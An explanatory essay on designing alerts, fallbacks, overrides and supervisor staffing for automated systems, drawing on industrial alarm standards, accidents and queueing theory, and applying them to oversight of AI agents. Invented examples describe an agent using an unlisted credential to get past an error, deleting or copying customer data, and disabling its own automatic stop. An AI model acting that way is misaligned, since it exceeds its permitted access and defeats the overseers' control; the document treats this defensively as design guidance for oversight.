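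The cost of a false alert should include its effect on later responses. At the company's looser cut-off, each percentage point drop in the response rate means supervisors miss about 0.2 more true alerts a day. If a harmful session costs $50,000 and half of interventions come in time, those misses cost about $5,400 a day. If 100 extra false alerts a day caused that drop, each would cost the company $54 in preventable harm, on top of the $25 it spends on checking an alert.

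## What an alert should say, how it is ranked and whom it reaches

Even a true alert won't prevent harm if the person who gets it doesn't know what to do. Chemical plants and refineries therefore have a rule that an alarm must call for a specific action that the operator still has time to take. This rule underlies the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a sound or light that alerts the operator to a fault or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens (2021) advises engineers not to set up an alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond.

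Many signals fail this test. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, excludes normal events, such as a pump stopping when it should, and information meant for a manager or maintenance technician. These can go in a log. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that the operator must have enough time to carry out the response before the situation gets worse. Most of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms in the intensive care study would also fail, because they didn't require treatment.

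In September 2022, two workers died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after an alarm that had no defined response. The alarm signalled a high liquid level in a drum in the fuel gas system. The control room operator radioed colleagues outside to check the drum, and they began draining it by hand, a routine job. But the drum had filled with naphtha, a flammable liquid, from a valve the operator had opened less than half an hour earlier. Workers released some of it onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire.

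The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the refinery had no written instructions for a high level in that drum. If the refinery had told operators to first find and shut off the source of the liquid, they might have acted differently. During a similar overflow in 2019, operators closed the naphtha valve before the liquid reached the furnaces.

### Reviewing each alarm

Engineers call the review of a plant's alarms "alarm rationalisation". According to the International Society of Automation, reviewers compare each existing or proposed alarm with the plant's criteria. If an alarm passes, they record its set point, cause, consequence and operator action, and give it a priority. exida also lists the time to respond.

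Without a written entry, operators may disagree about what an alarm is for. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, had qualified operators rate the same alarms in a realistic plant simulator. Of 13 operators who rated one alarm, five said it called for action, three said it called for a check, two only noted it, two found it of little use and one called it a nuisance. The two groups tested scored 0.18 and 0.20 for agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from vague categories in the questionnaire, which Atkinson was testing.

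Safety calculations often assume much more consistent behaviour. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows analysts to assume that a basic safety alarm and its operator reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. A tenfold reduction requires the response to succeed at least nine times in ten. Atkinson complains that safety studies often claim this reduction without real justification.

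The same review works for AI agents. Here is an invented entry for an agent that starts using a credential, such as a password or access token, that its task doesn't call for:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent logs in with a credential that is not on its task's approved list |
| Possible causes | The agent found a token and is using it to get past an error; an attacker has hijacked the agent; the approved list is out of date |
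| Consequence if nobody acts | The agent deletes live customer data or copies it elsewhere |
| Action | Pause the agent, revoke the credential and check the log; if the list was out of date, correct it and let the agent resume |
| Time to respond | 10 minutes for deletions, because the system holds them for that long; none for copying |
| Priority | High if the credential gives access to live data, otherwise low |
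| Recipient | The engineer on duty, who can pause agents and revoke credentials without asking anyone |
| Sign that the action worked | The system rejects the credential, and the agent has no commands waiting |

Writing down the time to respond shows that the engineer can prevent a deletion by responding within ten minutes, but that the agent may finish copying the data before the alert appears. The company therefore has to block unlisted credentials automatically or accept that the alert will reveal data theft only after the fact. At PocketOS, where nothing delayed the deletion, the alert would have been too late to prevent either harm.

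### The Milford Haven explosion

Even good alarms can overwhelm an operator if too many sound at once. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the plant exploded. HSE's 1997 investigation report found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control screens gave no overview of the process, which might have exposed the mismatch, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have helped the operators look for the cause, but would not have repaired the valve or corrected the decision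 to keep the unit running.

HSE later commissioned a survey of alarms in chemical and power plants, which *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) summarises. The survey found that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. EEMUA, the equipment users' association, based much of its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, on this work. The guide first appeared in 1999 and reached its fourth edition in 2024.

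### Targets for the number of alarms

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from a chemical engineering body, collects the main targets from EEMUA 191 and the two standards:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator | About 1 in ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% |
| Split by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

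An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The target for the average alarm rate is based on the IChemE Safety Centre's rough estimate that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. The Centre says the targets suit large plants with central control rooms and may need adjusting elsewhere. Atkinson puts the industry average at two to four alarms in ten minutes, so many plants would miss the target.

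The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes may be too high when they arrive together. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1972 study in which skilled operators facing seven simultaneous alarms never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one.

Targets can also seem better supported than they are. EEMUA 191 sets another target for how useful operators find their alarms, based on the questionnaire that Atkinson tested. The first edition warned that this target came from industrial experience rather than theory. Atkinson found that the third edition kept the target but dropped the warning.

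At the company with 48,000 agent sessions a day, the looser cut-off produces about 3.5 alerts every ten minutes, and the stricter one produces an alert about every 22 minutes. If one person handles them all, only the stricter cut-off meets the target. But ten minutes may be the wrong amount of time to allow for an alert about an agent. An engineer might dismiss an obvious false alarm in 30 seconds, but need an hour to trace what an agent did with a stolen password.

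A monthly average can mask a dangerous flood of alarms. A five-hour flood like the one at Milford Haven takes up only 0.7% of a 30-day month, so it would meet the 1% target, although it would exceed the limit on alarms in any ten minutes. At Toledo, 3,712 alarms sounded in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes, shared among the control room operators, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. In 2024, the CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate, and ISA had agreed by May 2025 to do so, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

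### Deciding which alarm comes first

Operators use priorities to decide which alarm to deal with first, and this only helps if most alarms are not urgent. An operator who gets one alarm every ten minutes gets 144 a day. Under the recommended split, about 7 of those are high priority, 22 medium and 115 low. The IChemE Safety Centre concludes that if a plant has many more high-priority alarms than that, either it is grossly unsafe or its engineers have set the priorities wrongly.

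A sensible ranking is based on both the size of the harm and the time left to prevent it. Suppose one alert warns of a $50,000 loss in 30 minutes and another of a $10,000 loss in five, and each takes four minutes to deal with. A supervisor who starts with the more urgent alert prevents both losses, while one who starts with the larger loss has only a minute left for the smaller one, which is not enough to prevent it.

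One fault can also set off several alarms. If a pump fails, the operator may get alarms for the pump, low flow and a rising tank level. The IChemE Safety Centre says it is a common mistake to give causes and effects similar priority, because the operator then has to work out which alarm to tackle. It suggests starting a clean-up with the few alarms that repeat most often, and checking how much proposed changes would have helped with the past month's alarms.

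### Alerts that state how likely the danger is

An ordinary alert looks the same whether the monitor rates the danger as nearly certain or only slightly likely. A likelihood alert shows how probable the danger is, for example by using amber for possible problems and red for probable ones.

Suppose the company keeps its looser cut-off but marks every session above the stricter cut-off in red and the rest in amber:

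| Colour | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | about 17 | about 48 | 26% |
| Amber | about 5 | about 432 | 1% |

Supervisors can check the 65 red alerts immediately and look at the amber ones when they have time. If they match their responses to the share of true alerts in each colour, they would catch about as many harmful sessions as with the stricter cut-off alone, and could find another five among the amber alerts. Labelling the red alerts "harm likely" would be misleading, because only about one in four is true.

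Experiments on likelihood alerts have had mixed results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz reported in 1988 that such alerts could help people divide their attention between tasks. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared them with ordinary alarms in a laboratory, where participants did a second task at the same time. Those with likelihood alerts trusted the system more, complied more with its alarms and did better at both tasks. But Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did no better with three levels of alert than with two. A few levels may help people decide what to check first, but each additional level gives them more to interpret.

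### The Coventry experiment

An alert can also indicate that a supervisor probably doesn't need to step in. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested such an alert at Coventry University with 24 people acting as remote operators of self-driving vehicles. Each participant watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes per fleet, and had to spot stuck vehicles and hand them to another operator.

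Each vehicle appeared as a video with a coloured border. Green meant the vehicle was moving. Amber appeared after it had stood still for ten seconds and meant the stop was probably temporary. Red meant the vehicle might be stuck. A timer showed how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a short message gave the reason, such as congestion.

In the last stop of each trial, Bogg and Birrell withheld the amber alert but left the timer running. Half of these stops were designed to prompt an intervention. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the stop was designed to prompt it (p = 0.004) and when it wasn't (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. The amber alert therefore reduced both unnecessary and wanted interventions.

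Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle sits still, and that the alert relieves this pressure by making the vehicle seem aware of the situation. Participants were much more likely to intervene in longer stops (a correlation of 0.83). Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs, which lasted 45 seconds on average, accounted for 54% of unnecessary interventions. Participants said they could not tell whether the passengers were making progress, and some asked for a camera inside the vehicle or updated messages.

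The timer was always on, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Participants found it useful, but a running clock might also have encouraged them to step in. They had also learned to expect an amber alert, so they may have taken its absence as a fault, which wouldn't happen in a system that had never used one. The alert was always missing from the last stop of a trial, so tiredness or impatience may also have affected their responses.

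Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when all is well and send no message when it is unsure. That could work for someone watching nine screens, but a supervisor of thousands of agents would not notice a missing message. Silence could also mean that the connection had failed. An explicit request for help seems safer. Participants in the experiment intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not.

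### The emails at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stock trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its computers had been reporting since before the market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

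In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server would start running it as soon as certain customer orders arrived.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system emailed a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. About 11 came every ten minutes, which would have counted as a flood if they had been alarms. A single alert with a running count would have given the same information.

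The wording also failed to convey the danger, since someone who knew that Knight had given up Power Peg years earlier might have been reassured to read that it was disabled. The emails gave staff almost 90 minutes to find the fault, but nobody was assigned to act on them. When an alert goes to a whole group, each person can assume that someone else is handling it. It is safer to send it to one person on duty who has the authority to stop the system, and then to a second person if the first does not acknowledge it.

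When the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders over 45 minutes. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw a huge position building in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their main risk monitor gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the account's $2 million limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

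Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the losses.

### What to tell the person taking over

A supervisor who gets an alert has to understand a situation that began without them. A briefing from the offshore safety group HPOG recommends that operators be able to tell quickly what caused an alarm, how serious it is and what to do next. They should also have enough time to act and know when the situation is back to normal. For an autonomous system, they also need to know what it was about to do. In the invented credential case, the alert could contain:

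| What the engineer needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | While fixing a page on the test website, it logged in to the live database with an administrator password it found in a settings file |
| What it was about to do | Delete the customer table |
| What can still be undone | The deletion has not run; the agent has already copied 200 customer records, and revoking the password will not bring them back |
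| How long is left | The deletion will run at 14:30 |

A clock time is better than "ten minutes left", which is wrong by the time the engineer reads it. The account of what happened should come from the system's logs where possible, because the agent's explanation may be mistaken. The alert should separate what the engineer can still prevent from what has already happened, so that they don't investigate the copied records while the deletion goes ahead.

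Sometimes an operator can identify a problem from one extra measurement. After the Toledo fire, the refinery added an alarm that compares two level gauges on the drum. One gauge is accurate only for the watery liquid the drum normally collects, while the other works for any liquid. If their readings differ by more than 10%, the drum probably contains a flammable liquid such as naphtha, and the operator knows this before sending anyone to drain it.

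After the supervisor acts, the system should report whether the action worked. In the credential case, the engineer might revoke the password and close the alert while the deletion is still waiting to run. A message at 14:26 that the password no longer works but the deletion is still scheduled would give the engineer four minutes to cancel the deletion.

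## Deciding what stops the system when nobody answers

The engineer on duty may be asleep or busy with another alert when the warning about the scheduled deletion arrives. The company has to decide in advance what the agent does if no reply comes. It has five main options:

| Fallback | What the agent does | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on as if there had been no alert | The alert is probably false or the harm is small | Nothing limits the harm if the alert is true |
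| Continue with reduced powers | Reads data but can't delete or send it | Only a few kinds of action are dangerous | The company has to know which kinds those are |
| Hold | Keeps its place and waits for an answer | Waiting does little damage | Work piles up overnight |
| Undo | Restores the data to an earlier state | A good copy exists and nothing has left the company | It can't recall a payment and may erase good work |
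| Stop | Ends the task and loses its access | Any further action could be harmful | It may leave a job half finished |

If an organisation never decides what should happen when nobody answers an alert, the system usually keeps running. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on 97 emails about a faulty server, and it started trading at 9:30.

The company can also use several fallbacks in turn. The agent might lose its power to delete when the alert goes out, pause after two minutes without an answer, and lose all access after ten. A false alarm then causes little disruption if someone answers it within two minutes.

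### Veto or consent

If a supervisor doesn't respond, an action goes ahead under a veto but is blocked when the system needs consent. The choice between the two therefore depends first on whether the supervisor has enough time to stop the action. If the supervisor would be too late in more cases than the organisation has said it will accept, a veto is not enough, and the system must either stop automatically or wait for consent before acting.

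In the earlier example of a runaway machine, 14% of responses missed the 45-second deadline. If the company has promised to prevent the damage in 95% of cases, it can't rely on its supervisors alone. If the machine takes five seconds to halt, an automatic stop has to trigger within 40 seconds of the anomaly, unless a supervisor has already stopped the machine or decided that the alert is false. Clicking "seen" on the alert should not cancel the automatic stop.

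Consent removes the deadline but makes every action wait, including the harmless ones. Compared with a veto, it saves on average:

- saving per action = chance of harm × share of vetoes that come too late × loss

At the company with 48,000 agent sessions a day, 1 session in 2,000 is harmful, and a harmful session costs $50,000. If 14% of vetoes come too late, asking for consent saves about $3.50 a session, much less than the $25 it costs to check a session. For a riskier kind of action, such as deleting a live database, the chance of harm might be 1 in 100. Consent would then save $70 each time, which is more than the check costs.

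This calculation assumes that the monitor flags every harmful action and that the person asked for consent rejects every one. Requiring consent is more useful if the monitor misses some, because a veto can't stop harm that nobody notices, and less useful if people approve requests without reading them.

### Ten seconds in an automated car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that steer and control their own speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record. The driver does not have to watch the road, so the regulation has to cover cases where the driver fails to respond.

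When an automated car needs the driver to take over, it shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. It must step up the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The system keeps control of the car until it stops.

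For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to come to a standstill first if nobody responds. The distance this takes grows quickly with speed:

| Speed | Travelled in 10 seconds | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m |

Roadworks or a fallen load may appear much closer than that. The car must then signal the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, and it can slow down while it waits. If a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver. It may also begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

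Ten seconds is too short for some people to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds without time pressure. But a slow driver can still take over while the car is braking, and if the driver never responds, the car stops.

The car also checks that the driver is available before it needs them. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't found at least two in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and within another 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over. A company could similarly send its on-call engineer a test message at the start of each shift and reduce the agents' powers if nobody replies.

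### Five seconds in an aircraft

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so TCAS orders the pilots to climb, descend or level off. They have five seconds to start. If TCAS then strengthens or reverses the order, they have only 2.5 seconds, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024).

At low altitude, the first order may come just 15 seconds before the aircraft are closest. If the pilot of a level aircraft takes five seconds to start a normal climb of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft gains about 210 feet by then, but only about 85 feet if the pilot takes ten seconds.

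Some autopilots can carry out a TCAS order without the pilot. Otherwise, the aircraft stays on its path if the pilot does nothing, and TCAS may strengthen or reverse the order. If both aircraft have TCAS, their orders are coordinated, with one crew ordered to climb and the other to descend. If one crew does not react, the other may still avoid a collision, although this is less reliable than both crews responding.

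The pilots may also hear instructions from air traffic control that conflict with TCAS. The FAA advises them to follow TCAS, because the controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction. Aircraft have collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or high ground take precedence over TCAS. Pilots can't work out this ranking in five seconds, so they have to learn it beforehand.

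### Kill functions in financial markets

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. A companion rule for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, states that alerts have to be this fast to be effective.

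Even after a fast alert, the firm has to wait for a person to act. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so a five-second delay would have cost it roughly $850,000. If staff had then taken two minutes to understand the alert and press the button, Knight would have lost another $20 million. The kill function would have cancelled the orders still waiting, but Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought.

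The EU rules therefore also require automatic limits. Firms must block orders that are too large or outside a set price range, and limit how many messages they send. They must also count how many times a trading strategy repeats, and after a set number the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A limit like this could have helped at Knight.

Each firm has to choose its own limits, and a limit set too high gives no protection. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, lists these controls among the areas where national supervisors have applied the rules differently. The limits may also become outdated. The law firm Linklaters notes that small changes to an AI trading model could add up to a large, untested change in its output.

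### How much an operator alarm counts for

Process plants calculate whether they need an automatic stop as well as an alarm. Suppose a tank's pump fails to switch off once a year, and the company will accept one spill in 1,000 years. The tank's protections together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000.

IEC 61511, the international safety standard for process plants, and HSE's guidance both let a company assume that an alarm in the ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. The alarm therefore cuts the expected spills to one every ten years at best. The company needs a further reduction by a factor of 100, for example from an automatic valve that fails at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

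Even a factor of 10 may be too high. The supervisors of the runaway machine are late in 14% of cases, so they reduce the damage by a factor of only about 7, and by less if any alarms fail to sound.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the alarm and the valve fail independently. If both use the same level sensor and it sticks once in every 50 overfills, together they can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 50, however good the valve and the operator are. Separate sensors help, but poor maintenance could still disable both.

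### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if the operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned the Army about automatic mode in the 1990s.

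The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot system misclassified it as a radar-homing missile. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, probably because it lost power in a way the aircrew couldn't see. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired a missile.

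By this account the crew made the decision to fire, so the case was not purely a failure to veto. But they had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

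Hawley writes that commanders then added a check by putting the launchers on standby while keeping the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but with the system in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile hit a US Navy F-18.

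The officer had given consent without realising it, because the same command both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. A crew could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair, since the board knew in hindsight what the missile was about to hit. An AI agent could have the same design fault if its "resume" button also approved a queued deletion.

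The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for the Iraq war. The batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many flights and up to 62 Patriot units in operation, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

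The Board recommended more operator control, but operators also needed the skills to use it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

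Requiring consent carried its own risk. After the second shooting, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it, so the rule effectively made Patriot unusable against them. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. All nine earlier engagements had succeeded or probably succeeded, so automatic fire had also protected people.

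### When a false stop does harm

An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt a system that was working properly. A car that brakes for nothing can cause a crash, and Uber held back its test car's emergency braking in Tempe partly for this reason. Removing the stop avoids that harm but leaves the real emergencies to the supervisor. A better approach is to compare the two costs:

- stop automatically when true alerts × loss prevented > false alerts × cost of a false stop

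The agent company gets about 17 true alerts and 48 false ones a day at its stricter cut-off. If stopping a session after a true alert saves $50,000, stopping every flagged session saves money overall as long as each false stop costs less than about $18,000. At the looser cut-off, with 22 true alerts and 480 false ones a day, a false stop would have to cost less than about $2,300. The company might therefore pause agents at the looser cut-off and end their tasks only at the stricter one.

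A supervisor can make false stops rarer. If 86% of alerts at the stricter cut-off get a correct answer in time, the automatic stop handles only the other 14%, or about two harmful sessions and seven harmless ones a day. The supervisor then mainly saves harmless work, since the automatic stop would have caught the harmful sessions anyway.

Designers can also make each false stop less harmful. The United Nations regulation limits how hard a car normally brakes for an unresponsive driver. A car stopped in a traffic lane is still a hazard, so the regulation allows self-driving above 60 km/h only in cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

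In aviation, the FAA accepts that TCAS will sometimes give unwanted orders, particularly when aircraft land side by side. It still advises pilots to obey unless they are certain which aircraft caused the order and that this aircraft poses no danger, because they may not be able to judge this in time. It also tells them to manoeuvre no more than necessary, since a violent climb or descent can injure people on board. ACAS Xa, a newer version of the system, gives fewer orders and protects equally well.

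### Systems with no safe state

Some systems are dangerous to stop. An agent moving customer records between databases may leave half of them in each if stopped partway, and a trading firm that shuts down suddenly may still hold shares that are losing value. The EU's AI Act calls for people to be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but engineers may first have to design a safe state for the system to stop in.

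They can divide the database move into batches that either finish completely or change nothing, and keep the old database until the move is done. A stop then takes effect at the end of the current batch. A three-minute batch can add up to three minutes to the system's response time, so the batches must be short enough to fit the time available. If the agent is also copying records to a stranger, the company should cut the agent's outside connection immediately and let the batch finish.

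When no state is entirely safe, the fallback has to be the least dangerous one. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions left behind. For Patriot, the least dangerous fallback depended on the threat. Holding fire made sense with thousands of friendly aircraft overhead, but could have been disastrous under a heavy missile attack. If conditions can change this much, someone needs to be responsible for changing the fallback when they do.

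### Who may override the stop

People may switch off an automatic stop that keeps interrupting their work or interferes with other equipment, as Uber did with its test car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Pilots can set TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, to show nearby aircraft without issuing avoidance instructions. The FAA allows this in some cases, such as taking off towards a helicopter the pilots can see, but tells pilots to restore the full mode as soon as possible.

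Banning every override would be unsafe too, because automatic stops can be wrong. Stopping the system should be easy, and bypassing a stop should be difficult. Under the EU regulation's chapter on *General Organisational Requirements*, a firm's compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Before a blocked order can be released, the risk management function must check it and a designated person must authorise it, and this is allowed only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

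Similarly, drivers of automated cars can take over by steering or braking, but the off switch must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver has to restart the engine before using the automation again. The car also needs a working recorder of the interactions between driver and automation, so that investigators can establish what each did.

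A company running AI agents could require a record like this invented one before anyone bypasses a stop:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop | Automatic pause when an agent uses an unlisted credential |
| Scope | One agent, for tonight's database move only |
| Reason | The new database's password is not yet on the approved list |
| Requested by | The engineer running the move |
| Approved by | The risk manager on duty, at 19:40 |
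| Protection meanwhile | The password can't delete anything, and the old database stays in place |
| Ends | 22:00, when the stop turns itself back on |

The agent must not be able to approve its own request or edit the record. If an agent found the password for its own stop, as the agent at PocketOS found a token, it could switch the stop off. The company therefore has to keep the stop's controls in a separate account that no agent can reach.

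Someone should also read the records regularly. If engineers bypass the same stop every week for the same good reason, the company should correct the approved list or the threshold before people get used to switching the stop off.

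## How many systems one person can supervise

Every alert and request for consent takes a supervisor's time, so if one person covers too many systems, a warning can go unread until the harm is done. An organisation can estimate how many systems one person can cover from how often each one needs attention and for how long. The estimate must also allow for waiting time and for days when many systems need help at once.

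### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can run at once the "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, N, which is how long it works acceptably without attention. Interaction time, I, is how long a person then spends getting the robot going again.

- fan-out = N ÷ I + 1

If an AI agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, the supervisor can help six other agents while it works, so one person can supervise seven. If the agents worked alone for an hour between requests, one person could supervise 13. Cutting the help to two and a half minutes per request, perhaps with a better briefing, would have the same effect and may be easier.

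Seven agents is an upper limit, because it requires the supervisor to be busy every minute and each agent to ask for help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. If one request takes ten minutes instead of five, all the agents after it have to wait.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how many robots people actually manage and work backwards to how much attention each one takes. If a supervisor can keep only five agents busy on the same 35-minute cycle, each agent takes seven minutes, not five. The extra two minutes may go to choosing which agent to help and remembering what it was doing.

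### Adding the time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, corrected the formula for waiting. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator hasn't yet registered that it needs help. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, call these the queue wait and the situational awareness wait. Both add to the time each request takes:

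- fan-out = N ÷ (I + waiting time) + 1

If the agents in the example wait two minutes in a queue and another three for the supervisor to notice them, the fan-out falls from seven to four.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with people directing several simulated drones under different levels of automation. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even under management by exception, where there should be little queueing because the automation goes ahead unless the operator objects. Those reductions would cut the seven agents to about two and four, respectively.

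The percentages come from one simulation of identical, independent drones, so they would be a poor correction factor for other work. But they suggest that a supervisor on the loop can reach the limit of their attention well before they run out of time.

Capacity also depends on what the supervisor has to do about each problem. In the remote monitoring experiment by Bogg and Birrell, each vehicle had a problem about once every ten minutes, or about 54 problems an hour for nine vehicles. Participants only had to hand each problem to a colleague. If the colleague needed two minutes to resolve each one, nine vehicles would create about 108 minutes of work an hour. One person might be able to watch nine such vehicles, but resolving their problems would take at least two more people.

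### Queues at the supervisors' desk

At the looser alert threshold, the company with 48,000 agent sessions a day gets about 20 alerts an hour. If each takes six minutes, that makes two hours of work every hour. Two supervisors could keep up only if they were never idle. Because alerts arrive at random, they will sometimes have nothing to do, and the queue will keep growing.

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the mathematics of such queues for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. The result that applies here, called Erlang C, uses the number of supervisors, s, the hours of work arriving per hour, a, and the average time to handle an alert, h:

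- X = (aˢ ÷ s!) × s ÷ (s − a)
- chance that everyone is busy = X ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aˢ⁻¹ ÷ (s − 1)! + X)
- chance of waiting longer than t = chance that everyone is busy × e^(−(s − a) × t ÷ h)

With three supervisors, X is 4 and the other terms add up to 5, so all three supervisors are busy 4/(4 + 5) = 4/9 of the time. Multiplying 4/9 by e^(−1/3) gives a 32% chance that an alert waits more than two minutes.

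| Supervisors | Share of time each is busy | Chance that everyone is busy | Chance of waiting over 2 minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 32% | 2 min 40 s |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 9% | 31 s |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 2% | 7 s |

The time an alert spends waiting for a supervisor counts towards the required time. If an alert can wait only two minutes, a team of four will be late for 9% of alerts even if nobody makes a mistake. Cutting one supervisor would more than triple the share of late responses, even though the four are idle half the time.

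Sharing one queue makes long waits much less likely. If each of the four supervisors instead had a separate group of agents and a quarter of the alerts, the chance of an alert waiting over two minutes would be 42%, because one person could have a backlog while another had nothing to do. But with a shared queue, whoever picks up an alert may know nothing about that agent. If catching up adds three minutes to every alert, the four supervisors receive three hours of work each hour, and the chance of waiting over two minutes rises to about 41%, almost as high as with separate queues.

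### When one fault sets off many alerts

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently. Suppose instead that a login service fails and 60 agents ask for help at once. Four supervisors can together handle 40 alerts an hour, so the last of the 60 waits nearly an hour and a half. Another 20 alerts an hour arrive in the meantime, so clearing the backlog takes three hours.

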